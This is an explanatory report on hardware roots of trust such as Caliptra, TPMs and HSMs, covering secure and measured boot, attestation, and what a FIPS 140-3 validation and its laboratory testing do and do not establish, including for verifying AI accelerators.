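# Security certification of hardware roots of trust: what a FIPS 140-3 validation does and does not establish

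## What a hardware root of trust is and why it gets certified

A hardware root of trust is the chip, or part of a chip, whose keys and first code everything else in a device relies on. Laptops, phones, servers and AI accelerators contain one. Its code runs before any other, it holds secrets that the rest of the device can use but not read, and it can report to an outsider which code the device started. Governments and large buyers usually ask for a certificate rather than take the manufacturer's word that such a part works. In the United States and Canada, they chiefly ask for certification to FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for hardware and software that performs cryptography. Elsewhere, buyers mostly use the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products.

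The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *roots of trust* defines them as highly reliable components that perform critical security functions, and adds that they must be secure by design because other components trust them inherently. The international standard ISO/IEC 11889 defines the term more sharply. In the Estonian security glossary AKIT's rendering, under *root of trust*, the component must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". A virus scanner can check a program, the operating system can check the scanner, and lower-level code can check the operating system. This chain has to end somewhere, and nothing inside the device can check the last component.

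A hardware root of trust comes in several forms. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small standardised chip, often mounted beside a computer's main processor. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind it, a TPM generates and stores keys and attests to the integrity of the machine. A secure element is a tamper-resistant chip, found in bank cards and phones, that runs small applications and stores their keys. A hardware security module (HSM) is a hardened device that generates, guards and manages keys for an organisation, according to *What is Root of Trust?* by Entrust, which makes HSMs. Many large chips also contain their own security processor. NIST's *IUT List* (2026), which names the modules that laboratories are testing, included all four forms in late November 2026: a TPM from NSING, a smart-card product from Giesecke+Devrient, HSMs from Thales, and the secure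 enclave in NXP's application processors.

### From power-on to a signed report

Caliptra is a convenient example because its designers have published both the circuit description and the code. It is a security processor designed to go inside the processors, GPUs, network cards and drives of a data centre. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware consortium that maintains it, lists contributors from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and finishes its start-up work in under 200 milliseconds.

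Caliptra's processor is among the first on the chip to start when power arrives, and it starts from read-only memory (ROM), which holds code fixed in the silicon at the factory. Nobody, including the manufacturer, can patch this code afterwards. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* explains that the ROM in OpenTitan, another open root of trust, is kept as simple as possible for that reason. It does some minimal setup, authenticates the next stage and jumps to it.

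Caliptra's identity then comes from a random 512-bit seed, which the factory burned in scrambled form into fuses (bits that can change only once). At each cold start, the hardware unscrambles the seed with a key built into the circuit, derives from it a *device key* (a private signing key unique to the chip), and erases the unscrambled seed. The ROM can have the hardware sign with the device key but cannot read the key. In the factory, the manufacturer's certificate authority signed a certificate for the matching public key, and an outsider has little besides that certificate to connect the key with a genuine chip.

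The ROM must then check the firmware, the first code that the manufacturer can update, before running it. The firmware file contains the manufacturer's public keys, but a forger could include his own instead. So the ROM computes a hash of the key list, a 384-bit fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the input changes, and compares it with a fingerprint that the factory burned into the fuses. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification, the boot fails if the two differ. If they match, the ROM checks that the manufacturer has not revoked the key in use and verifies the signature on the file's header. The header contains the hash of a table, and the table contains the hash of each piece of firmware, so signing the header protects the whole file. The ROM also rejects firmware whose security version number is lower than a counter in the fuses. This stops anyone from reinstalling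 an old, correctly signed release with a known vulnerability, though a manufacturer may disable the check.

A signature check decides whether code may run. It leaves no record of which code did run, and a manufacturer may have signed dozens of versions. *Measured boot* supplies the record: each stage hashes the next one before starting it, and stores that hash, the measurement, where later code cannot rewrite it. Caliptra keeps measurements in registers that firmware can add to but not set freely. Adding a measurement $m$ replaces the register's value $R$ by

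$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. CHIPS Alliance illustrates the use of this with three firmware versions, A, B and C, of which B has a known flaw. One device goes from A to C without a restart, another from A through B to C. Both started with A and both now run C, so a record of the first and the current version could not tell them apart. The cumulative register can, because version B had no means of removing its own trace from it.

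Measurements also shape the keys. Under a scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), the ROM takes a secret $S_0$ that descends from the fuses and computes

$$S_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}\big(S_0,\; H(\text{firmware}) \,\|\, \text{security state}\big)$$

where HMAC is a hash with a secret key and the security state covers such things as whether a debugging port is open. (The formula is slightly simplified.) The ROM derives a fresh signing key from $S_1$ and issues a certificate for it that contains the firmware's hash. The firmware repeats the step for the code after it. If somebody alters the firmware by one bit, the chip derives a different key, and the old certificate no longer fits.

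An outsider can make use of all this through *attestation*, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the code it runs. The outsider, usually called the verifier, sends the device a random number. The device signs that number with the last key in the chain and returns the signature, the certificates and a log of its measurements. Starting from the manufacturer's certificate, the verifier checks that the manufacturer vouched for the device key, that each firmware hash matches an approved value, and that the log reproduces the value in the register. The signed random number shows that the response is not a recording of an earlier one. Someone must supply and sign the list of approved values, which the Trusted Computing Group calls a reference integrity manifest.

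If every check passes, the verifier knows that whoever answered has access to this device's secrets. To conclude that a genuine chip answered, the verifier must also believe that the secrets never left it. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that an attacker who has obtained the seed can derive the keys below it and impersonate the part, and that an attacker in the supply chain has essentially unlimited time to try. The Caliptra specification leaves factory security out of scope, and its threat model also excludes attacks that open the chip's package, although it calls for chip makers to shield the fuses so that reading them ruins the part.

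A second dependence is on the chip's other firmware. Caliptra verifies its own firmware, but in the simpler of its two operating modes it only stores the measurements that the other firmware sends it. In that mode, a report on the main processor is only as reliable as the code that took each measurement.

### Who vouches for the part

A buyer can check very little of this alone. The seed is secret by design. The published source code describes the block that a chip should contain, but doesn't show what the factory actually built. Cutting a chip open destroys it and reveals only what was in that one chip. Yet the buyer is fully exposed to any flaw in the chip, because the security of cryptographic mechanisms depends directly on the module that implements them, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025). (FIPS 140-3 takes its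 requirements from the 2012 edition of the same standard, ISO/IEC 19790.) Certification allows a few specialists to examine the module on everyone's behalf.

A validation involves four parties. The vendor makes the product, documents it and hires an independent, government-accredited laboratory. The laboratory tests the product against the standard and writes a report. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, reviews the report and issues the *validation*, the official finding of conformity. The fourth party is the buyer. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, is binding on US federal agencies that protect sensitive information with cryptography, and anyone else may adopt it. For those agencies, NIST treats data encrypted with unvalidated cryptography as unprotected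 plaintext, according to its page *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. The same page set September 21, 2026 as the last day agencies could use modules validated under the older FIPS 140-2 in new systems.

According to NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026), the vendor contracts with the laboratory, and the laboratory pays NIST's fee before the government review begins. The buyer depends on the result but is not a party to either agreement. At the end of November 2026, laboratories were testing 226 modules, and another 181 were with the CMVP.

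FIPS 140-3 validation applies to a *cryptographic module*, the set of hardware, firmware or software that performs cryptography inside a boundary the vendor declares. A module need not be a root of trust, and many on NIST's lists are just software libraries. CHIPS Alliance also sees no need for Caliptra, which is a root of trust, to be validated on its own. Validation becomes relevant when a larger product containing Caliptra seeks it, for instance when a cloud provider wants to certify an encrypted link whose keys trace back to a Caliptra identity.

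FIPS 140-3 holds every module to one published list of requirements, graded in four levels, whereas the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) evaluate each product against its own claims. A document called the security target sets out what the product claims to protect and against whom, and a laboratory evaluates those claims under the supervision of a national scheme. An evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7 indicates how deeply the evaluators looked, and a score called attack potential rates how much time, skill, knowledge and equipment an attack would need. A current certificate covers Nvidia's software for running several operating systems on a vehicle computer. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (2026), a record in a public collection of certificates, lists the Dutch scheme, the laboratory SGS Brightsight, the level EAL4 with an added requirement for handling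 reported flaws, and a validity of five years. The level alone doesn't show what the evaluators examined, which is described in the security target.

### Certification, attestation and audit

People often run these three together, and the confusion matters more for a distant verifier than for an ordinary buyer.

A FIPS 140-3 validation certifies a design, specifically a named version of a module in a named configuration. A vendor may label a product as compliant only while the product uses that version. The certificates that NIST (2025) publishes state that no reliability testing was done and that neither the US nor the Canadian government gives a warranty. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a Level 2 validation, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped obtain it. Every H100 of the validated version and configuration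 shares that certificate, which does not change if someone tampers with one of the chips in a warehouse.

An attestation describes one device at one moment, and no laboratory or government takes part in it. A chip that no one has evaluated can produce a valid attestation, and a verifier who checks the signature cannot tell it from one produced by an evaluated chip. The signature also cannot reveal a mistake in the ROM. If an attacker can make the ROM measure one program and run another, the device will sign a false report with a valid key.

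In an audit, an outside party examines what the client asks it to. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, reviewed Caliptra's ROM and firmware for Microsoft, which provided the testing objectives. Caliptra's developers had fixed all the reported findings by October 13, 2023. Such an audit can look for flaws that no standard lists, but it covers only what the contract specifies and only the version of the code reviewed.

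Caliptra also shows how much the three can differ. A slide deck from CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes the design as audited under a review programme of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, and as "CMVP capable". "CMVP capable" fits a design that could go through validation, but it does not mean that Caliptra has done so.

### The verifier who does not own the chip

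A regulator, or the other side of an international agreement, might want to check a company's claim about its AI chips, such as where they are or what they have been running. The verifier would query the chips and rely on the root of trust in hardware that the company owns, houses and powers.

NIST did not write FIPS 140-3 for situations where the module's operator is the party under scrutiny. The standard warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and it makes the operator responsible for seeing that the module's security is good enough for the owner of the information. Some protections also do not help a verifier who distrusts the chip's owner. For example, Caliptra lets an owner burn extra random bits into a new chip so that a thief who copied the factory seed cannot impersonate the chip later, which is a sensible defence for an owner who distrusts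 the supply chain.

NVIDIA runs the public service that provides the certificates for checking attestations by its devices, so a verifier has to trust the company's records as well as its chips.

Certificates for AI hardware will keep arriving. A security module for Nvidia's Vera processor joined the CMVP's queue on August 21, 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026). A verifier presented with a certificate for such a module would need to believe that the chip responding is genuine, that its key has never left it, that the ROM does what the documents describe, that the reported hashes correspond to code someone has understood, and that an owner with a motive, a laboratory and a year to spend has not broken into the chip. Which of those beliefs does the certificate justify?

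## What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3 itself contains almost none of the requirements that a module must meet. Its technical part is three pages long and consists mostly of references. NIST takes the requirements from ISO/IEC 19790 and the tests from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, and changes parts of both through seven publications of its own, SP 800-140 and SP 800-140A to F. A reader needs all of these documents to determine what a certificate claims.

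### How the documents fit together

ISO/IEC 19790 sets out what a module must do. For each requirement, ISO/IEC 24759 adds the evidence that the vendor must supply and the steps that the laboratory must carry out. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* explains that both standards let a national *validation authority*, here the CMVP, make certain changes. The CMVP has amended the annexes on documentation and on the *security policy*, the public document in which a vendor describes the module and how to operate it. It has replaced the annexes that list approved algorithms, approved ways to generate and exchange keys and to authenticate an operator, and metrics for side-channel tests.

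NIST also publishes implementation guidance, which interprets individual requirements for particular technologies. Its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* records four rounds of changes in 2026, the latest on November 20. Two modules can therefore be validated under somewhat different interpretations of the same standard.

FIPS 140-1, published in 1994, already had four levels and eleven areas. FIPS 140-2, published in 2001, printed its requirements in full and was free. NIST moved to the international standard because companies now build and sell commercial cryptography worldwide, and because US law directs agencies to adopt voluntary consensus standards where possible, according to its May 2019 notice in the Federal Register. Of the seventeen organisations and individuals that had commented, eleven supported a revised standard, but seven worried that researchers, academics and small organisations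 would have trouble obtaining a standard that ISO sells. NIST now gives away a limited number of copies under licence. FIPS 140-3 describes its major changes as limited to new requirements on *non-invasive security*, meaning protection against side channels (physical by-products of computation, such as timing or power use, that can reveal secrets).

### What the standard claims for itself

FIPS 140-3 applies to modules that protect sensitive but unclassified information. NIST designed the requirements to help protect government or commercial data from adversaries such as "hackers, political activists, and economic competitors". It says the primary goal of an effective security system is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

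These are only examples, so the list does not rule out a foreign intelligence service or the module's own owner. But it suggests that the drafters had in mind outsiders who want someone else's data. The comparison of cost and payoff is different for an owner who forges his own chip's reports, because a government may gain far more by hiding something from a treaty partner than a thief would from stealing commercial data.

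Both NIST and ISO/IEC warn that conformance is "not sufficient" to ensure that a module is secure. The ISO/IEC warning appears in the scope of the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, as ANSI's standards shop reproduces it, and again in the introduction to the 2025 edition. The warning is justified because a module can have every protection the standard requires and still contain a programming error that lets an attacker in.

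### The eleven areas

The requirements fall into eleven areas: module specification; interfaces; roles, services and authentication; software and firmware security; operational environment; physical security; non-invasive security; management of sensitive security parameters; self-tests; life-cycle assurance; and mitigation of other attacks. Most of what follows on how each area varies by level is based on a one-page summary matrix from atsec, a company that runs a testing laboratory.

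**Specification and boundary.** The vendor must declare the *cryptographic boundary*, an explicit perimeter around all of the module's hardware, software and firmware. It must also describe every component, list the approved functions, and have each service indicate when it is using an approved algorithm. For a root of trust, the boundary is probably the vendor's most important choice. It can enclose a whole plug-in card, a single chip, or one block inside a larger chip. NIST calls such a block a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem and has allowed several of them to share a certificate since February 2026. If the boundary encloses only an AI accelerator's security processor, the validation does not cover the firmware on the rest of the chip. That firmware may include the code that takes the measurements, as in the simpler of Caliptra's two modes.

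**Firmware security.** A module must check the integrity of its own code with an approved technique. At Level 1 this can be a plain hash. Level 2 requires a digital signature or a message authentication code computed with a secret key, and Levels 3 and 4 accept only a signature. An attacker who can rewrite both the code and its stored hash will pass a hash check, but cannot produce a new signature without the vendor's private key. All of these techniques establish only that the code is what the vendor released, not that the vendor wrote it correctly.

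ROM is a special case, since no earlier code exists to check it. In April 2026, NIST rewrote its guidance on what it calls non-reconfigurable memory. The definition now depends on whether a technology can be programmed only once or rewritten many times, and the guidance sets out the evidence a vendor needs to claim the status. That evidence concerns only whether the memory can change, so it does not establish that the contents are correct.

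FIPS 140-3 requires a module to run some self-tests at start-up, before it offers any service, including an integrity check on its code and tests of critical functions. Other self-tests run when particular conditions arise. These test a cryptographic algorithm, check that the two halves of a new key pair match, or authenticate new firmware before it is loaded. NIST's guidance on loading firmware mentions a trust anchor such as the hash of a public key, which is how Caliptra's fuses work. Self-tests are good at catching broken circuits and corrupted files, but they are much weaker evidence against an attacker who controls the module's code, because the attacker can make it report that all the tests passed.

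FIPS 140-3 sets requirements for managing two kinds of *sensitive security parameter*. A *critical security parameter* is a secret, such as a private key or a password. A *public security parameter*, such as the public key a chip uses to check its firmware, need not be secret but must be protected from unauthorized changes. The requirements cover random number generation; the creation, entry, output and storage of keys; and *zeroization*, which means erasing secrets so that nobody can recover them. At Level 1, zeroization may be procedural, meaning that the operator does it by following instructions.

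A key is only as strong as the randomness used to generate it. NIST strongly recommends that vendors evaluate physical noise sources under several operating conditions, and will require them to do so from January 1, 2027.

When people transfer keys by hand, Levels 1 and 2 allow the keys to enter or leave the module unencrypted. At Levels 3 and 4, the keys must be encrypted, sent over a protected channel, or split so that no one person holds the whole key. These rules restrict how a key leaves the module but don't forbid its export. That may suit an HSM, whose owner needs backups, but it is a serious gap for attestation, which depends on the signing key never leaving the chip. Whether a module can export a given key is found in its security policy and can't be inferred from its level.

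**Life-cycle assurance** covers how the vendor develops, tests and delivers the module. The vendor must track every version of every component, using an automated system from Level 3 upwards. It must also provide a *finite state model*, which lists every state the module can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The vendor must test the module's functions at all levels, and at Levels 3 and 4 it must also test the module's individual parts. At Level 4, the documentation must state what has to be true when each component starts and what should be true when it finishes. The delivery rules also become stricter, from requiring instructions for initialising the module at Level 1 to requiring the operator to authenticate with information supplied by the vendor at Level 4.

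These requirements do not cover the factory, where a root of trust usually gets its seed. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2012), the edition behind FIPS 140-3, has clauses on configuration management, design, development, vendor testing, delivery and end of life, but none on manufacturing.

The vendor must also specify every path by which data enters or leaves the module, and Levels 3 and 4 add a trusted channel for sensitive data. The operational environment is the operating system underneath a module, which matters mostly for software. The area called "mitigation of other attacks" covers defences that the standard does not address elsewhere. Up to Level 3 the vendor only has to specify these defences; at Level 4 it must also supply requirements against which a laboratory can test them. Non-invasive security has its own row in atsec's matrix, with testing at Levels 3 and 4, but actual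 certificates depart from this, as the example below shows.

### The four levels

The cryptographic techniques are the same at all four security levels, according to ISO/IEC, so a higher level does not mean stronger encryption. A Level 1 software library and a Level 4 hardware module can use the same algorithm with the same key length. The levels differ mainly in how the module controls its operators and how well it resists attack by someone with physical possession of it. NIST explains the levels by the value of the data (from low-value administrative records to data that protects lives) and by the module's surroundings (from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location).

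| Level | Authentication of operators | Enclosure and tamper evidence | Tamper response with zeroization | Abnormal voltage and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None required; roles are logically separate | Production-grade components | None required | None required |
| 2 | By role or by individual identity | Opaque covering that shows signs of tampering | None required | None required |
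| 3 | By individual identity | Strong enclosure or coating; protection against direct probing | When someone opens a cover or door | Protective features, or testing |
| 4 | More than one factor | As at Level 3, with stricter demands | Envelope that detects attempts to get in | Protective features; also defences against fault injection |

The last column covers security failures that can occur when a chip is outside its normal operating range. An attacker may heat the chip, cool it or give it too little power to try to make it skip a check or expose a secret. *Environmental failure protection* means features that guard against this, such as a sensor that shuts the module down. A Level 3 vendor can instead choose environmental failure testing, in which a laboratory takes the module outside its normal range and confirms that its security does not fail. NIST added guidance on environmental testing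 on November 20, 2026. Fault injection is a more precise attack, such as a voltage pulse timed to disrupt a single instruction, and the matrix requires defences against it only at Level 4.

The module gets a level in each area, and its overall level is the lowest of these, leaving out any area that does not apply. For example, SecurityBrief UK reports that Yubico's YubiKey 5 FIPS Series of login keys has an overall Level 2 although its physical security is at Level 3. A reader who cares about one property should therefore look up the level for that area. An overall Level 2, which Nvidia's H100 has, guarantees tamper evidence but not a response to tampering.

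Some requirement areas do not apply to every module. NIST's certificate #5581 covers the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, at Level 1 and lists physical security as "N/A" because a library has no enclosure to assess. Protecting the computer that runs the library is left to its operator.

### One chip or several

Physical security also depends on what the certificate calls the *embodiment*. A single-chip module is one integrated circuit. A multi-chip embedded module is a board with several chips that sits inside a larger product. The Thales Luna K7 in NIST's *Certificate #4684*, a plug-in card for a server or security appliance, is a multi-chip embedded module. A multi-chip standalone module is a complete box.

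The same level can require different protections for these forms. A card or a box has room for a lid, a switch underneath it and a battery, so opening the lid erases the keys even when the power is off. At Level 4, the sensors must surround the circuitry so that drilling through the side also triggers them. A single chip has to rely more on its material. At Level 3 it needs a hard coating or a strong package, and at Level 4 it needs a coating so firmly bonded that removing it will probably wreck the chip.

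atsec's matrix ties tamper response at Level 3 to covers and doors, and a sealed chip has neither. A Level 3 chip may therefore have nothing that notices an intrusion and erases the keys in response. It depends instead on the attacker damaging the chip, or at least leaving marks, on the way in. Marks are useful to an owner who can inspect the device. A remote verifier will not see them, and an owner who made them has no reason to report them.

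### The 2025 edition

ISO and IEC published new editions of both standards in February 2025. According to atsec's *Exciting News* (2025), the CMVP, the laboratories and the vendors had spent about five years collecting problems with the old editions. The new ISO/IEC 19790 rewords and rearranges the requirements, adds some and removes redundant ones. It also brings ISO/IEC 17825, the standard for side-channel tests, into the annex on non-invasive attacks, and covers attestation for the first time.

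ISO/IEC defines *attestation* as a process that lets an entity outside the cryptographic boundary securely verify the module's identity and other characteristics. The entity uses an *attestation record*, which the module generates and which contains measurements of its internal components. These measurements can include hashes or copies of software, firmware or hardware components, as well as configuration settings, register contents and fuse values. An *attester service* is a service that requires the module to have an identity and to generate such a record. A new Annex G, on secure development, manufacturing and operation, lists the attestation standards and methods that a module must follow.

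This would bring a validation closer to what a remote verifier wants, since laboratories could examine attestation and the standard would at least address manufacturing. But the attester service is defined as something a module *can* support, so a module without one may still conform. The record also covers components *within* the module, which leaves out the main processor when the boundary encloses only a security processor. A verifier of AI chips mostly wants to know what that main processor is running.

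The CMVP does not appear to have adopted the 2025 edition. FIPS 140-3 cites the 2012 edition by year but adds that the latest edition applies, which, read literally, would have switched every new validation to the 2025 text as soon as ISO published it. According to the Federal Register notice, however, NIST intended to refer to a specific version that it finds acceptable, and kept the freedom to adopt a different standard if it judged a later ISO text inadequate.

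NIST has followed the notice in practice. It still tells readers to obtain the 2012 and 2017 editions on its page about the standards, last updated in November 2025, and it did not mention a switch in any of the guidance changes it announced between then and November 20, 2026. atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025) describes a 2025 talk in which Carolyn French, the new edition's lead editor, listed areas where the CMVP would have to write guidance before switching. A FIPS 140-3 certificate is therefore still evidence of conformity to requirements that ISO and IEC published in 2012 and corrected in 2015, as NIST interprets them today.

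### Reading a certificate

The YubiHSM 2 is a small HSM that Yubico makes mainly for servers. NIST's *Certificate #5302* (2026) is one page long, and most of its lines limit the scope of the CMVP's findings.

*Standard, status and dates.* The FIPS 140-3 certificate is active. The CMVP issued it on June 3, 2026, and its sunset date is June 2, 2031. When a certificate lapses, the CMVP moves it to a historical list, which NIST tells agencies not to use for procurement decisions. Sunset dates vary. NIST's *Certificate #4962*, a Level 3 certificate for the Thales Luna G7, runs only to February 6, 2027. Its caveat begins "Interim validation", a category the CMVP has used to work through its backlog.

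The module's overall level is 3, so it reached at least Level 3 in every area that applied to it. Because it is a single-chip hardware module, the considerations about coatings and covers apply.

Under the *Caveat* line, the finding holds only when the module operates in *approved mode*, which provides only approved services, and only if the owner installed, initialised and configured the module as section 11.1 of the security policy prescribes. There is also "no assurance of minimum security" for keys and other parameters loaded from outside, or for any that the module establishes using them.

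The first two conditions depend on what the operator does, so a verifier who relies on the certificate also needs evidence that the particular device is in the right mode and configuration. The third concerns keys that are generated outside the module and loaded into it. If such a key is weak, it stays weak however well the module protects it. The same problem arises when a root of trust gets its seed from factory equipment, whether or not its certificate has this caveat.

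The YubiHSM 2 certificate marks three of the eleven areas "N/A". One is the operational environment, for which atsec's matrix has no entries at Level 3. Another is mitigation of other attacks, where the vendor evidently claims no extra defences. The third, non-invasive security, is more surprising, because atsec's matrix lists side-channel testing at Level 3 and this testing was the major novelty of FIPS 140-3. The certificates of the two Thales modules have the same three exceptions. A buyer who knew the published requirements but not the exceptions would wrongly assume that all three validations included side-channel testing.

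The certificate has 29 entries for approved algorithms, including AES for encryption and several functions for generating keys and for creating and checking signatures. The validation does not cover any other cryptographic functions the device may offer.

Penumbra Security tested the module, and the module's validation history contains a single entry, marked "Initial". Later changes to a module can add entries. The Luna K7, for instance, has validation dates in April 2024 and July 2025. A validation also specifies hardware and software versions. The Luna K7's record in sec-certs' *Thales Luna K7 Cryptographic Module* lists five hardware versions and pairs firmware 7.8.4 with four versions of the bootloader, the code that starts the firmware.

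The YubiHSM 2 also had a certificate under the old standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #3916* lists the same overall level but only one exception, mitigation of other attacks, while the new certificate lists three. The increase does not mean that the product's side-channel protection got worse, because FIPS 140-2 had no separate area for non-invasive security and so could not list an exception for it.

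Yubico (2026) announced certificate #5302 under a headline about strengthening the "hardware root of trust for critical infrastructure". But the certificate describes a "multi-purpose cryptographic device", and none of the eleven requirement areas in FIPS 140-3 covers whether a module is fit to serve as a root of trust.

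## How a module is tested and validated

According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), a vendor seeking a FIPS 140-3 certificate for a security chip first defines the module's boundary, modes of operation and services, and decides how it will handle algorithms and randomness. The vendor then gives its documentation to the laboratory it has hired, and either sends the chip there or sets it up for testing at the vendor's premises.

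NIST bars a laboratory from testing a module if the laboratory designed, coded or built any part of it, wrote its original design documents, or has a financial stake in it. The laboratory may still write several of the documents that it later checks, including the security policy and the finite state model, as long as it only rearranges existing vendor material and can trace each statement back to that material.

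A tester who has passed the program's exam performs or witnesses every test. If the chip fails a requirement, the laboratory tells the vendor, who corrects the fault, and the laboratory tests again. According to NIST, the CMVP has no detailed information about the module at this stage. A certificate doesn't show how many attempts the module needed.

### From a requirement to a test

ISO/IEC 24759 presents each requirement as an *assertion*, a statement copied word for word from ISO/IEC 19790 that must be true of the module at a given level. The *vendor evidence* is what the vendor must supply, and the *test evidence* is the set of instructions for the tester. ISO/IEC also expects vendors to use the document to check their modules before submitting them to a laboratory.

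Assertion AS02.13, for example, covers components inside the boundary that a vendor may exclude from the requirements. It states that these components do not interfere with the module's secure operation. The vendor provides a document describing them, and the matching test, TE02.13.01, requires the tester to verify from that document that they will not interfere. In the model answer in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources*, the tester cites the document, section and page, and concludes that the components are passive electronic parts with no influence on secure operations.

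That is convincing for a resistor. But the test does not require anyone to open the module and compare it with the description, so a tester could complete it correctly using an inaccurate description. Other tests might expose the error.

By NIST's count, almost 200 tests require the tester to confirm that the vendor's documents contain certain information and that it is accurate, and about 50 more require the tester to verify a statement from the documents. The other tests require the tester to inspect source code or run the module, according to NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*. Reading the code can reveal a service that the documents omit or a key that the firmware never erases. Running the module shows whether it behaves as described. For example, a laboratory must test zeroization on each type of flash memory a product uses, because the types read and write data differently. Physical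 tests also require the actual module and sometimes destroy it.

Since September 2024, the laboratory's report has had to cite exactly where in a document the tester found the information, without repeating it. For documents other than the security policy and the source code, the CMVP needs only the laboratory's assurance that it has checked them. Government reviewers can ask for more, but otherwise they rely on the tester's reading of documents they may not have seen.

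### Testing the algorithms

The laboratory cannot submit the module until its algorithms have passed separate tests under the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP). NIST's server supplies inputs such as keys and messages, the module computes the results, and the server compares them with the correct ones. According to NIST's *CAVP handout*, an implementation that deviates from the algorithm's instructions will fail.

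This is a very good test for honest mistakes. Modern ciphers mix their inputs so thoroughly that a wrong constant or a skipped step spoils nearly every output. It is a poor test for anything that happens only on rare inputs. AES, the standard cipher, works on blocks of 128 bits. If a maker built in a circuit that releases the key on receiving one particular block, a million random test blocks would trigger it with a probability of

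$$\frac{10^6}{2^{128}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-33}.$$

Correct answers also do not show how long the computation took, how much power it used, where the key came from, or whether the product uses the algorithm properly. For example, AES-GCM, a common way of encrypting and authenticating data, becomes insecure if a product uses the same key and starting value for two messages, even though each result is correct by itself. NIST has separate guidance on this danger, and the laboratory must confirm that the module meets every requirement in an algorithm's standard that the CAVP does not test.

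Some algorithms are listed on a module's certificate without having been tested. When NIST approves a new method before a CAVP test exists, its guidance may let the vendor affirm that the implementation is correct. The certificate then marks the method "vendor affirmed", and neither program gives any assurance about it. These gaps in testing can be short. The test for deriving keys in TLS 1.3, a protocol that secures web traffic, became available in January 2021, and NIST required it for modules submitted after June 30 of that year.

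### Testing the source of randomness

Since April 2022, NIST has issued separate certificates for *entropy sources*, the components that supply a module with unpredictable bits. These sources must conform to NIST's SP 800-90B, which measures unpredictability as *min-entropy*. If an attacker's best guess at the next sample is right with probability $p$, the min-entropy is $-\log_2 p$ bits.

The simplest estimate in SP 800-90B counts how often the most common value occurs. From $L$ samples, the evaluator takes that value's share $p$, adds a margin for chance, and converts the result to bits:

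$$p_u = p + 2.576\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{L-1}}, \qquad H = -\log_2 p_u$$

The factor 2.576 corresponds to a 99 percent confidence interval. Suppose the most common value makes up 2 percent of a million samples. Then $p_u$ is about 0.02036, and $H$ is about 5.6 bits per sample. A module that needs 256 bits of entropy for a key would have to collect at least 46 samples.

A source that repeatedly counted from 0 to 49 would also score 5.6 bits, although anyone could predict its output. SP 800-90B therefore has nine more estimators for sources whose samples may depend on each other. Several of them look for repetition and patterns, and would detect the counter immediately. The evaluator uses the lowest result.

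They would not catch a maker who cheats competently. Let the chip contain a secret key $K$ and no noise source, and let it output

$$x_i = \mathrm{AES}_K(i), \qquad i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

cut into bytes. In a million bytes, the most common value will make up about 0.41 percent, so the formula gives about 7.9 bits out of a possible 8. The other estimators will not find a pattern either, because a practical test that told these bytes from random ones without knowing $K$ would amount to a break of AES. SP 800-90B also calls for samples from many restarts, which would expose a generator that always began at $i = 1$, but the maker can keep the counter in memory that survives a loss of power. Whoever knows $K$ can compute every byte in advance. For that person the entropy is zero, and so is the secrecy of any key the chip generates.

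Min-entropy depends on what the attacker knows, which the statistics can't capture because they depend only on the samples, so NIST also requires an *entropy assessment report* that explains how the source works and why it meets the standard. Two CMVP reviewers read it alongside the test data. Reviewers had long required vendors to justify using XOR to combine the outputs of several ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose timing jitters slightly. NIST added this requirement to its guidance in April 2026. The concern is reasonable because oscillators on one chip can influence each other, and the combined output may then look random while containing less entropy than the vendor claims.

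A design report protects well against a vendor who has misjudged a noise source, but less well against one who describes a real noise source and builds something else, because detecting the substitution requires comparing the report with the finished circuit.

### How often testing finds something

The available figures are old. In October 2002, Annabelle Lee, then director of the CMVP, presented a NIST survey at a conference. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reported that about half of the modules submitted for validation had security flaws and nearly all the products had documentation errors. LinuxSecurity's *FIPS Testing Finds Lots Of Mistakes In Crypto IT* reported that 80 of 164 modules had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management, and that 88 of 332 algorithm implementations had security flaws. NIST's *CMVP handout*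 put the share of modules with flaws that vendors corrected during testing at 61 percent. The companion handout on algorithms gave 8 percent.

These numbers are strong evidence that independent laboratories find errors that vendors miss, at least in the products of that time. They don't show how many errors the laboratories missed. A figure of 61 percent could mean that the laboratories found nearly everything, or that the modules were so poor that even a shallow examination found flaws. NIST also used the figures to promote the program, and it is unclear from the handouts how serious the flaws were.

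No comparable figure exists for FIPS 140-3. In 2025, NIST was still reconsidering how to collect such statistics after the change of standard.

### Review by the CMVP

Once the laboratory considers the chip conformant, it submits its report and the security policy through a NIST tool called Web Cryptik. NIST (2026) describes the CMVP as a program that "validates third-party assertions" about modules. Its reviewers read the laboratory's report and ask questions about it, but they do not test the chip.

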